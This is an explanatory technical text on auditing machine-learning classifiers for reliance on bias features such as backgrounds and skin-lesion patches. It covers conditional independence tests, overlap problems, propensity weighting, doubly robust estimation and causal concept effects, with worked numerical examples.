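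Because each test can fail differently, several studies run three and take a majority vote. Penzel and colleagues found this useful when they tested 20 features of a network that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights. One test, CMIknn, which estimates shared information from nearest neighbors, flagged almost every feature throughout training, while the other two agreed on fewer. But voting doesn't replace a correction for multiple testing, because all three tests use the same images. A vote can also discard a correct result if only one test can detect a curved relation.

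### Information about the bias feature inside the network

Seo and colleagues apply the within-class comparison to a network's internal features, F, which are the numbers that its last layer combines into a score. They measure the dependence with the *conditional mutual information*:

I(F; B | Y) = I(F; B, Y) − I(F; Y)

The first term on the right is the information in F about the bias feature and the label together, and the second is the information in F about the label alone. The difference is zero exactly when F ⊥ B | Y. Seo and colleagues estimate each term by training another network. Each estimate is a lower bound, so the difference can be too high or too low.

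On the Waterbirds test set, an ordinarily trained network scored 0.482. The maximum score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, because the backgrounds are balanced within each class. By this estimate, the network's internal features contained about 70% of the information needed to identify the background.

Conditional mutual information depends on the mix of images as well as on the classifier. The second classifier in the invented example has a gap of 20 percentage points within each class on any mix of images. But the conditional mutual information between its yes-or-no answers and the bias feature is 0.054 bits in the balanced test set and 0.023 bits in the original dataset, where the bias feature varies less within each class.

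Seo and colleagues argue for testing F based on an experiment with CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They trained a network to classify hair color, with gender as the bias feature, then refitted only the last layer after resampling the images to reduce the imbalance between classes. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 19 percentage points and average accuracy across the groups rose by 8, although the internal features had not changed.

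The authors conclude that accuracy by group can make a network look fair while its features remain biased. This is a good reason not to use worst-group accuracy as a measure of what a network has learned. But the refit may also have made the output less dependent on gender, and the output is what affects the people whom a classifier sorts. The information in the output can't exceed the information in the features:

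I(Ŷ; B | Y) ≤ I(F; B | Y)

A value of zero for F guarantees independence for any last layer. A positive value doesn't show that the current last layer uses the information, so an auditor of a finished classifier should test its output. Testing F makes more sense when engineers plan to reuse the features for another task or add the measure to the training objective.

### Object positions and bird markings

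Reimers and colleagues introduced the within-class test in a 2020 paper, where they applied it to two published classifiers that detect 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs from the MS COCO dataset. They used RCOT with a significance level of 0.001. The table shows for how many of the 80 object classes the output depended on each feature.

| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
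| Area in the image | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the center | 24 | 31 |

Chance can't explain these numbers, since 960 tests at this level would produce about one false positive. The contrast between horizontal and vertical makes sense because ML-GCN's training flipped images left to right at random, so the training data didn't favor either side. Horizontal position matters for more classes than whether an object is in the left or right half, which suggests a difference between the middle and the edges, where the frame may cut objects off.

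It is less clear that the classifiers use vertical position itself. Objects low in a photograph are often close to the camera and therefore large, and area mattered for almost every class. The test held only the object's class fixed. The dataset records area, so an auditor could hold that fixed too and see for how many of the 51 classes position still matters.

ML-GCN's output did not depend on area for seven classes, including toasters and hairdryers. The authors suggest that the network may recognize these two from context. But each appears in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per class, so the test may have had too little data.

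The same problem affects their study of birds. They restricted a bird species classifier to white-crowned and white-throated sparrows, which differ mainly in their yellow lores (the patches between eye and bill) and white throat markings. They tested the area and color of both markings on all 120 available images. None of the four tests was significant, with p-values between 0.33 and 0.45, and they concluded that the classifier used neither the size nor the color of the markings.

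With 120 images, an ordinary correlation test at the 0.05 level has an 80% chance of detecting a feature that accounts for about 6.5% of the variation in the output within a class. If the feature accounts for 2%, the chance is about one in three. The actual test was probably less sensitive. If only the white-throated sparrows have these markings, the area is zero for every bird of the other species, so only about half of the images are informative. The feature would then have to account for about 13% of the variation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

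More data would not fully solve the problem, because the test compares birds of the same species. A classifier could identify white-throated sparrows solely by whether a white throat is present and give the same score to large and small throat patches. The null result is therefore compatible with heavy use of the markings.

### The skin-lesion audit of 2021

The 2020 paper also tested whether a prize-winning skin-lesion classifier used shape symmetry, which dermatologists consider when they diagnose melanoma. Symmetry appeared to affect the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not the score for melanoma (p = 0.632). A year later, Reimers and colleagues retrained classifiers of the same design and tested them on a larger dataset, with a different measure of symmetry. This time, all nine melanoma scores depended on asymmetry and none of the six keratosis scores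 did.

The 2021 study tested 23 outputs. Fifteen of them, nine for melanoma and six for seborrheic keratosis, came from three network designs and varied in how they combined predictions for altered copies of an image. The other eight were the class scores of an ensemble of five networks, modeled on the winner of a 2019 competition. For most features, the test images were the 10,015 photographs in HAM10000, a public collection of skin lesion images. The authors ran three tests (partial correlation, FCIT and HSIC) at the 1% significance level and counted a feature as used if at least two were positive.

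They chose four controls that should be almost useless for diagnosis: the lesion's orientation in the picture, its symmetry about a random axis, its position in the image archive, and the digit its outline most resembled according to a network trained on handwriting. They report that a majority of tests flagged a control in 2 of 92 cases, and that the control was archive position both times. Their table of results contains a third case, random symmetry for vascular lesions. The counts below come from that table.

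| Feature | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC | At least two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four controls (out of 92) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Age (out of 23) | 20 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Sex (out of 23) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Skin color (out of 23) | 11 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Colored patches (out of 23) | 15 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

If the controls are irrelevant, a test at the 1% level should flag about one of the 92 cases. Partial correlation did so, but HSIC flagged 12, or 13%. Differences in spread between the classes could explain this. A positive result from HSIC alone is therefore weak evidence, and eight of the 12 HSIC positives for sex came from HSIC alone. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) notes that studies of sex bias in skin-lesion classifiers still disagree.

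The tests also disagreed about dermoscopic structures, which are patterns such as streaks and globules that doctors look for under magnification. HSIC flagged them in 20 outputs, and partial correlation flagged them in four. The authors infer that a lesion with many structures is harder to classify, but not more likely to be placed in any particular class. They may be right, but HSIC is hard to rely on here because it had a high rate of positives among the controls.

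The result for age is more reliable, because partial correlation flagged age in 20 outputs and almost never flagged a control. FCIT flagged age in only four, which fits its low sensitivity in the brain-scan simulations. But the classifiers may be responding to lesion severity, which can differ between younger and older patients with the same diagnosis, rather than to signs of age such as body hair. A statistically significant dependence can also be very weak. With 10,015 images, a correlation of 0.026 is significant at the 1% level but accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation.

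The study measured skin color from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of each picture, where the color also depends on the lighting and the camera. In the ISIC 2019 data, Drenkow and colleagues found that recorded skin color was not informative about malignancy, while attributes linked to the camera or clinic were the most informative. The 14 positive results may therefore partly reflect where each picture came from. The archive position, which the authors had chosen as a control, may also partly reflect the source, because images from one source have consecutive numbers. Penzel and colleagues later used the number as a stand-in for the source.

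Many of the 23 outputs come from the same networks, so they are not independent evidence. The ensemble's training data included HAM10000, so it may have been tested on images it had already seen, and its results may understate the dependence.

### Colored patches and children's moles

The most striking result was for colored patches, where the test flagged 22 of 23 outputs. The patches are large colored shapes next to the lesion, and every image that contains one shows a benign lesion. A network could therefore learn that a patch means "benign". For this test, Reimers and colleagues used the first 10,000 images in the archive, over 9,000 of which came from a study of moles in children.

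No malignant lesion appears with a patch, so all the evidence comes from comparing benign lesions with each other. Benign lesions with patches are children's moles, while those without include moles from other studies. Children's moles may look different from adults', and the studies may have used different cameras. A network that did not use the patches but gave especially low melanoma scores to typical children's moles would fail the test.

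Patch area may therefore be confounded with source. Not every picture from the children's study has a patch, so an auditor could avoid this problem by testing only pictures from that study. If the scores still varied with patch area, a difference between studies could not explain it. A more detailed record of each mole's size and appearance would strengthen the comparison.

Penzel and colleagues repeated the audit on two networks trained to separate melanomas from moles, with over 33,000 images from the archive. One network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the other started from random weights. By the end of training, the tests flagged all four bias features in both. Among the medical features, the pretrained network depended more on the lesion's border, while the other depended more on dermoscopic structures. The results support the finding that the outputs depend on the bias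 features within each class. They don't separate the effect of the patches from that of their source, because the images came from the same archive.

### Newer tests

The tests above work best when the bias feature is a single number, but recording a background as "land" or "water" discards most of its information. Simnacher and colleagues pass an image through a separate network that summarizes it as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then apply a standard test to the list. An auditor could treat the whole background this way. The choice of embedding mainly affects how often the test detects a real dependence. In the simulations, the test detected fewer real dependences when it used an embedding unrelated to the one that generated the outcome.

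They also applied the method to brain scans and personality traits in more than 8,600 healthy people, compared with 1,107 in the largest previous replication, and confirmed earlier null results. Because the sample was so large and the test had detected dependence reliably in simulations, these null results are much more informative than one from 120 birds.

Other recent tests use generative networks, which learn to produce realistic examples, to model how each variable behaves once the conditioning variable is known. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, test for changes in the average outcome. *Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (2026) extends the approach to changes of any kind. It trains the networks on one half of the data and computes the test statistic on the other, then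 swaps the halves and combines the results. This way, it never tests an example using networks trained on that example.

Better tests of this kind can't repair a label that is too coarse. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, show that replacing the tested variables with summaries is safe, though it may hide a dependence. They also calculate the false dependence that arises when a summary, such as a coarse class label, replaces the variable held fixed. If the output really is independent of the bias feature given the full target feature, holding only the summary fixed leaves a correlation of

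ρ = |λ| · √(R²_B · R²_Ŷ)

R²_B is the share of the remaining variation in the bias feature that the full target feature would explain, and R²_Ŷ is the corresponding share for the output. λ is the correlation between the two explained parts.

For example, suppose that among patients with melanoma, severity explains 4% of the variation in age and 25% of that in the score, and that λ is 1. The false correlation is then √(0.04 × 0.25) = 0.10. In an audit of 10,000 such images, an ordinary test would almost certainly flag age. Thams and Lundborg propose stating in advance how large √(R²_B · R²_Ŷ) might be, and rejecting independence only if the correlation is clearly larger. The data can't determine this tolerance, although a more detailed record of the target feature can show that a proposed value is too small.

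### Later audits

*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that judge from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready for harvest. Three tests on 194 images indicated that the networks relied on the diameter of the cauliflower's head, which farmers use, but also on the brightness of the image and the recording date. The tests found no sign that a network never trained on cauliflowers relied on any of the eight features tested. The authors also plotted output against feature value within each class, which shows whether the output depends on a feature, in which direction and roughly how strongly.

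Plants photographed on later dates are also more mature, so the dependence on date may come from growth that the label "not ready" doesn't capture. Unlike most datasets, this one includes a measurement close to the target feature, head diameter. An auditor could hold it fixed along with the label, although with 194 images the groups would be small.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated much of the procedure for text. A language model proposes possible cues as short computer programs, such as a check for the word "never". The system keeps cues whose association with a label remains significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and replicates on separate data. It then selects examples where a cue is present but suggests the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier gives that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. Finally, it edits the cues out of sentences.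 On a natural language inference task, the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Both models had learned from the same data, so this difference could not have been found from the associations in the data.

Researchers have also begun to check audits against models with known behavior. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced 130 object-recognition models, each built to depend on a particular attribute, such as color or background, to an adjustable degree. An auditor could reduce this dependence to find the weakest level that a test detects.

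Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained classifiers that each recognized one visual sign of melanoma, then checked whether several audit methods could identify that sign. For a sign called blue-whitish veil, they first compared images with high and low values, but the two groups differed almost four times as much in their blood vessels as in the veil. They then paired images that differed in one sign and closely matched on the other six. A regression of the classifier's score on all seven signs and the image's color identified the right sign in all 16 matched classifiers. This is encouraging for methods that use only observed images, but matching had removed most of the correlation between signs, which is the main difficulty in a real audit.

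They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. These classifiers had learned nothing about melanoma, but many image features could still affect their scores, and the paper's main method, which edits the images, found significant effects in them too. For the regression, the largest effect in the first of these classifiers was only 2.5% of the typical value for a real melanoma classifier, because its scores barely varied. The figure was 45% when effects were measured relative to the spread of each classifier's scores. Correlation tests use this relative scale, so an auditor who finds a significant dependence should also compare its size with the dependence in classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

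## Why are interventions hard to estimate from training data?

The effect of a background on a bird classifier's output depends on the sum Σₓ P(x | t, b) · P(ŷ | x), where t is the value of the target feature T (the bird) and b is the value of the bias feature B (the background). An auditor who has the classifier knows P(ŷ | x) exactly, but nobody knows P(x | t, b), which describes how a bird and a background turn into pixels. A dataset contains examples of this process only for the combinations of T and B that people photographed. A combination may be missing or rare, the classifier may have memorized the examples, and the labels for B may be wrong or absent.

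### Combinations that never occur

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 images of skin lesions whose diagnosis was certain, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images contain a colored patch, and none of the malignant ones do. An auditor can therefore observe how often a classifier outputs "malignant" for malignant lesions without a patch, but not how often it would do so if they had one.

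If p is the observed rate and r is the unknown rate, the effect of adding a patch to every malignant image is r − p. Because r lies between 0 and 1, the effect lies between −p and 1 − p. If the classifier detects 80% of malignant lesions, for example, a patch could lower that rate by up to 80 percentage points or raise it by up to 20. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The data halve that range, but it always includes zero, so even the direction of the effect remains unknown. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such a quantity *partially identified*, meaning that the observed distribution is compatible with more than one value.

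More images from the same archive wouldn't narrow this range. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, divide violations of overlap into structural ones, which come from systematic differences between groups, and random ones, which arise by chance in a finite sample. A larger sample helps only with the random ones. Kavak and colleagues conclude that if the class fully determines the bias feature, removing the bias is generally impossible without outside guidance.

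The average effect over all images is easier to bound, because the worst case applies only to the images without overlap. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, show that the width of the range then equals the share of such images, here 2,282 / 21,654, or about 0.105. Suppose that a patch lowers the rate of "malignant" outputs among benign lesions from 20% to 2%, and that p is again 0.8. The average effect is then between

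0.895 × (−0.18) + 0.105 × (−0.8) = −0.245

and

0.895 × (−0.18) + 0.105 × 0.2 = −0.140

This range excludes zero, so the auditor can conclude that patches make the output "malignant" less likely on average. But the range for malignant lesions, where a mistake is most dangerous, is as wide as before. The calculation also assumes that the figure for benign lesions reflects only the effect of the patch. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) points out that some benign images with patches show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

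Narrower bounds require an assumption about how fast the output can change. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, assume that the average outcome changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from the observed cases. For example, suppose no malignant image has a brightness above 0.6, where the detection rate is 70%. If the rate changes by at most 5 points for each 0.1 of brightness, it must be between 60% and 80% at a brightness of 0.8. The data can't confirm the 5-point limit beyond 0.6, so the auditor should report the range for several limits. Koo and colleagues reanalyzed a study of pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers, and found that apparent protective associations no longer held once they allowed modest variation outside the observed range. The approach suits a gradual feature such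 as brightness better than a patch, which is either present or absent.

Better records of the target feature can reduce overlap. An auditor of chest X-rays might want to hold fixed the size of the pneumothorax, the hospital and the year, because each could otherwise leave open a non-causal path between the drain and the score. With ten sizes, five hospitals and four years, there are 200 groups, and each must contain patients with and without a drain. Koo and colleagues make the general point that controlling for more variables can reduce confounding but makes overlap harder to achieve.

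If no reasonable assumption gives a useful range, someone has to create the missing images, for example by inserting patches into pictures of malignant lesions. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that Nauta and colleagues did this.

### Rare combinations and large weights

The Waterbirds training set has overlap, but only 56 of its 4,795 images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. For a rate of 0.5 measured on 56 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 56) = 0.131, or about 13 points. The margin for the difference in rates between these images and the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water is 13.4 points, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Halving that group's 13-point margin would take four times as many images of waterbirds on land.

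The best solution is a held-out set with enough images in every group. The rates within groups don't depend on how many images each group contributes, so an auditor can oversample rare groups. The table uses the group sizes from *Mind the GAP: Improving Robustness to Subpopulation Shifts with Group-Aware Priors* (2024).

| Part of Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 95% margin at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
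| Training | 56 | 13.1 points |
| Validation | 133 | 8.5 points |
| Test | 642 | 3.9 points |

If the 5,794 images in the test set had the same proportions as the training set, only about 68 would show waterbirds on land, and the margin of error would be about 12 points.

An auditor who can't collect balanced data can imitate it with *inverse-probability weighting*. Each image gets a weight of 1 / P(b | t), where P(b | t) is the probability of its background given its target feature.

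| Group | Images | P(b given t) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.05 | 20.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.05 | 19.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

After weighting, the 56 waterbirds on land represent all 1,113 waterbirds, and the 3,498 landbirds on land represent all 3,682 landbirds. The weighted share of "waterbird" outputs among images with land therefore estimates P(Ŷ = waterbird | do(B = land)). With only two classes, this is the same as measuring the rate in each class and averaging the two in proportion to class size. Weighting becomes useful when T consists of many measurements, so that few images match exactly on T and the auditor needs to model P(b | t), the *propensity score*.

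Large weights make the estimate unstable because a few images determine most of it. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) gives the variance in large samples. For the rate with land backgrounds, it is

(1/n) · E[(Ŷ_land − θ)² / P(land | T)]

Here Ŷ_land is the output an image would get with a land background, θ is its average, E is the average over all images and n is the number of images. The probability is in the denominator, so a class that appears on land 5% of the time contributes 20 times as much variance as it would if it always appeared there, and 100 times as much at 1%. A common rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)² / Σw². By this rule, the 3,554 images with land are equivalent to about 884 equally weighted ones, and the 1,241 with water to about 307.

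Two common remedies change the population under study. *Trimming* drops cases whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1. With a cutoff of 0.1, it would discard the whole Waterbirds training set, because both classes have a matching background 95% of the time. *Overlap weighting*, as *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) explains, weights each case by the probability of the bias-feature value it did not receive. A waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.95 and a waterbird on water 0.05. Because the weights are probabilities, none can exceed 1. In the skin-lesion archive, malignant lesions never have a patch, so their weight is zero. The method would give a stable estimate of the patch's effect, but only for benign lesions.

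### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting, an auditor can fit a model m(b, t) that predicts the classifier's output from the two features, and average its predictions with b set to the same value for every image. *Doubly robust* estimation combines this with weighting:

P(yes | do(b)) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ [m(b, tᵢ) + wᵢ · (ŷᵢ − m(b, tᵢ))]

The weight wᵢ is 1 / P(b | tᵢ) if image i has the value b, and zero otherwise. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the model m or the weights are correct. If m is correct, its errors average out to zero within each group, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, the second term estimates the model's average error and cancels it.

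Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, tested how well this protection works in smaller samples. They simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 people each, with a true treatment effect of 1, and measured each method's typical error (root mean squared error). In the results below, about 40% of the people received the treatment.

| Method | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
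| Weighting | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Outcome model | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Doubly robust | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Outcome model, wrong form | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Doubly robust, wrong outcome model | 0.14 | 2.11 |
| Same, with trimming at 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

With good overlap, correct weights almost fully corrected the error from the wrong outcome model. With poor overlap, the doubly robust estimate was typically off by twice the size of the effect. This was worse than using the wrong outcome model alone, because large weights multiplied that model's errors. Trimming greatly reduced the error, but the simulation was a favorable case for it because the effect was the same for every example. If a background matters more for some birds than for others, dropping images also changes the average effect being estimated.

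Doubly robust correction has recently reached image-generation methods. A diffusion model creates an example by removing noise from a random starting point step by step, using a network that predicts the noise. If the training data rarely combine a certain label with a certain attribute, the model tends to produce distorted examples of that combination. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target*, fine-tune an existing model towards a corrected target:

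target = old prediction + w · (true noise − old prediction)

The weight w is P(label) / P(label | attributes), which is large for rare combinations of label and attributes. Their proof that the correction reduces the error requires weights below 2, so they cap the weights at 1.9. For a waterbird on land in Waterbirds, the uncapped weight would be 0.232 / 0.0158, or about 15, so the cap would remove most of the correction.

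Tests of the method on rare combinations in two synthetic datasets measured the distance between generated and true examples. On a spiral-shaped dataset, the median distance fell from 4.79 to 3.66, close to the 3.77 achieved by a weighted model trained from scratch. Random weights produced roughly a third of this improvement, so some of it did not depend on estimating the weights correctly. On the other dataset, the distance barely changed (0.73 to 0.72). One of the combinations tested there lay where the training data had no examples, which the method's overlap assumption rules out.

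One experiment also used generated examples to retrain a classifier that predicts who will pass the bar exam. The gap in false positive rates between white and non-white candidates fell from 51 to 44 points in a single run, while duplicating misclassified examples reduced it further, to 31. The experiments used tables and numerical summaries of text, not images. The method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the label and the output. It may help with rare combinations, but the results give little reason to trust it for ones missing from the training data.

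### Images the classifier has already fitted

A classifier that reproduces every training label (Ŷ = Y) shows no gap within a class on its training images, so it would pass the test for every feature, even if it classified new images by the background alone. Testing its scores instead of its chosen classes doesn't solve the problem, because the scores may reflect how well it memorized each image.

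The training set is more informative about a network that has not fitted it completely. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds in three ways. The table shows each network's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

| Training method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits the data | 100% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% |
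| Stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% |

The early-stopped network did badly on the rare combinations in both the training and test sets, so an auditor could have seen the problem in its results on the training images. The fully trained network did much better on new images from the worst group, but its results on the training images showed no problem.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, report a similar pattern for chest X-rays. For an ordinary network, the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over five conditions, was 0.002 on the training images and 0.047 on the test images. With a training penalty meant to enforce equalized odds, it was 0.002 and 0.087. But the test set had only 234 images, and on a validation set of about 45,000 the difference was 0.007 for both networks, so the larger test gaps may be mostly chance.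 Their face recognition experiments are better evidence. In those, a penalty narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women on the training images but hardly changed it on new ones. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) also found differences between training and test fairness for several methods on data about criminal defendants, especially with few training examples.

The simplest solution is to set images aside before training. If nobody did, an auditor can split the data into five parts, train five networks with a different part held out each time, and test each network on its held-out part. This shows what the training procedure tends to produce, but the deployed network may differ from all five.

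### Unrecorded features and errors in the record

A test can only cover recorded features. An unrecorded feature can be a bias feature that the audit misses, or it can make a harmless feature look like a bias feature, as the older X-ray machine did in the earlier chest drain example. Susmann and colleagues note that without further assumptions, worst-case bounds on an effect always include zero if they allow for unmeasured common causes. An auditor therefore has to assume a limit on how strong an unrecorded feature could be.

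*Sensitivity analysis* turns this into a question that people who know the hospital can answer. Suppose that among patients with a pneumothorax, scores are 0.20 higher on average for those with a drain, and that the older machine took 70% of the images with a drain and 30% of those without. If the machine raises scores by δ whether or not there is a drain, it adds a spurious δ × (0.7 − 0.3) to the gap. It would have to raise scores by 0.50 to explain the whole gap. If radiologists think it could raise them by 0.10 at most, the machine explains at most 0.04 of the gap, and at least 0.16 needs another explanation.

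A *proxy variable* is a recorded variable that depends on the hidden one. Holding one imperfect proxy fixed leaves part of the non-causal path open, as with people's ratings of the heat in the ice cream example. Where valid proxies exist, Kavak and colleagues suggest *proximal* methods, which typically use two proxies with different roles. If the hidden variable is the hospital, one proxy could be the patient's postcode, which has no effect on the score except through the hospital. The other could be the file compression setting, which the hospital chooses regardless of whether a patient has a drain. The relation between the two proxies helps correct for what each misses about the hospital. But the data can't fully confirm that the proxies play these roles, so the method replaces one untestable assumption with others that may be easier to defend.

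Recording more attributes helps, but holding all of them fixed reduces overlap. Simnacher and colleagues used conditional independence tests on brain scans to check whether a smaller set of recorded attributes would be enough. Such tests can identify redundant attributes, but they can't detect one that nobody recorded.

Errors in the recorded values of B usually make a dependence look weaker, whereas errors in the class label can create a false one. Suppose annotators mislabel the background in a random 10% of the 1,113 waterbird images in the Waterbirds training set. They would label about 50 of the 56 land backgrounds correctly, but they would also label about 106 water backgrounds as land. Only 32.3% of the images recorded as "land" would show land, while 99.4% of those recorded as "water" would show water. The measured gap between the two groups would be the true gap multiplied by 0.323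 + 0.994 − 1 = 0.317, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 6.

The auditor can estimate this factor by checking a random sample of the records by hand, and then divide by it. This correction fails if the errors are related to the classifier's output. For instance, a program that records backgrounds automatically might mistake land for water whenever the bird looks especially like a duck. A classifier that uses only the bird would give those images higher scores, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that it depends on water.

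### Opposite effects that cancel

Even with perfect records, opposite effects on different images can cancel, as in the earlier example of birds facing left and right. The rates on the two backgrounds limit how many images this can involve. Suppose that, after removing all non-causal association, the rate of "waterbird" outputs for waterbirds is p₁ on water and p₀ on land. Let a be the share of waterbirds that would get "waterbird" on both backgrounds. Then a share p₁ − a would get it only on water and a share p₀ − a only on land, so the background changes the output for p₁ + p₀ − 2a of the waterbirds.

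The data don't determine a, because each bird appears on only one background. The smallest possible value of a is zero or p₁ + p₀ − 1, whichever is larger. If both rates are 0.9, the background may affect anywhere from none of the birds to 20% of them. If both are 0.5, it may affect anywhere from none to all of them. High accuracy on both backgrounds therefore limits the possible cancellation.

Liu and colleagues note that the same limit applies to individual treatment effects in medicine. Comparing rates within subgroups where the effect might differ, such as birds facing left and birds facing right, partly addresses this, but it divides groups that may already be small. Splitting the 56 waterbirds on land in half leaves 28 in each subgroup, which gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

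Cancellation can also occur across values of the target feature. The *generalised covariance measure* (GCM) is a conditional independence test that predicts both B and Ŷ from T, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GCM averages this relation over T. If older patients get higher scores when their tumors are thin and lower scores when they are thick, the average may be zero. A version that weights values of T differently can detect such patterns, but someone has to choose weights that suit them.

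### What no test of conditional independence can guarantee

Suppose the auditor has exact tumor thickness and wants to hold it fixed instead of the diagnosis. This removes the problem of coarse labels, but no two tumors have exactly the same thickness, so the auditor has no group of patients to compare directly. Every test must therefore use data from tumors of similar thickness.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when the target feature T is continuous, no test can reliably detect whether a classifier's prediction Ŷ depends on the bias feature B given T without further assumptions. If a test reports a false dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which Ŷ ⊥ B | T holds and T is continuous, then it also detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence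 is and however large the sample. Such a test is no better than reporting a dependence in a random 5% of audits.

In an example from He and colleagues, the thirtieth decimal place of a tumor's thickness affects both the patient's age and the classifier's score, and nothing else connects them. Age and score are then independent given the exact thickness. But nobody would think to look at the thirtieth decimal, and without it, age and score appear strongly related among tumors of nearly equal thickness. For any real dependence, there is a conditionally independent distribution of this kind that a test can't distinguish from it. A test that never gives too many false positives therefore can't reliably detect the real dependence either.

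The theorem doesn't apply when T takes only a few values, because the auditor can then run an ordinary independence test within each class and combine the results. Holding a class label fixed therefore allows a reliable test, but it may test the wrong condition. The auditor can test a better condition by holding a detailed measurement fixed instead, but every useful test of that condition needs assumptions about how age and score vary with thickness.

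He et al. trace false positives in conditional independence tests to errors in estimating how the two variables depend on T. Shah and Peters designed the generalised covariance measure (GCM) so that an auditor can judge this risk. Its main requirement is that the product of the two predictors' mean squared errors is much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of images.

For example, suppose that age and score are each measured in standard deviations, and that both predictions miss the same slight curve in T, each with a mean squared error of 0.01. This shared mistake creates a false correlation of about 0.01, and the product of the errors is 0.0001. With 1,000 images, that product is well below 1/n, which is 0.001, and chance alone typically produces larger correlations, of about 0.03. With a million images, the product is far above 1/n, which is 0.000001, and chance produces correlations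 of only about 0.001. The test would then almost certainly report a false dependence, so larger audits need more accurate predictions.

Newer tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) compared several tests on difficult benchmarks from He and colleagues. All of them controlled false positives in the idealized "oracle" setting. In the more realistic settings, the paper's new test still controlled false positives reasonably well and detected dependence reliably, while the others had too many false positives, low power, or both.

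The best solution is to know how B depends on T instead of estimating it. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of one variable given T is known. An auditor building a test set can ensure this by assigning backgrounds at random, with chosen probabilities for each kind of bird. They can then redraw the background labels many times from the same probabilities, keeping the images and outputs fixed, and check whether the real labels are more strongly related to the outputs than the redrawn ones. The resulting p-value is valid even if T is continuous and its relation to the output is unknown.

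## What is learned by changing the bias feature directly?

An auditor who can run the classifier can paste the same bird onto a land background and a water background and compare the two outputs. Because the bird is the same in both images, it can't explain a difference between the outputs. This comparison works without a record of the target feature T, even for combinations of T and the bias feature B that never occur in the data. However, the auditor needs a way to change B without changing anything else the classifier responds to.

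### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the *causal concept effect* of a feature that is either present or absent as

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(B = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(B = 0)]

where f(X) is the output for image X and E is the average over images. If T blocks every non-causal path, this equals the average gap within values of T:

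CaCE = Σₜ [E(Ŷ | B = 1, t) − E(Ŷ | B = 0, t)] · P(t)

Conditioning and editing therefore estimate the same quantity. Conditioning compares different images that share a value of T, while editing compares two versions of one image. For the second classifier in the invented example, both give 0.20.

Pairs of images also show how much each individual output changes. In the earlier example, where water raises the score of left-facing birds and lowers that of right-facing ones, the causal concept effect is zero, but the output changes in every pair. An auditor with pairs can report the average absolute change as well as the average change.

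The definition depends on how the images are made. Pasting a car into a street scene adds only the car, whereas photographing a street with a car in it also captures the car's shadow. The two processes can give different effects for the same classifier.

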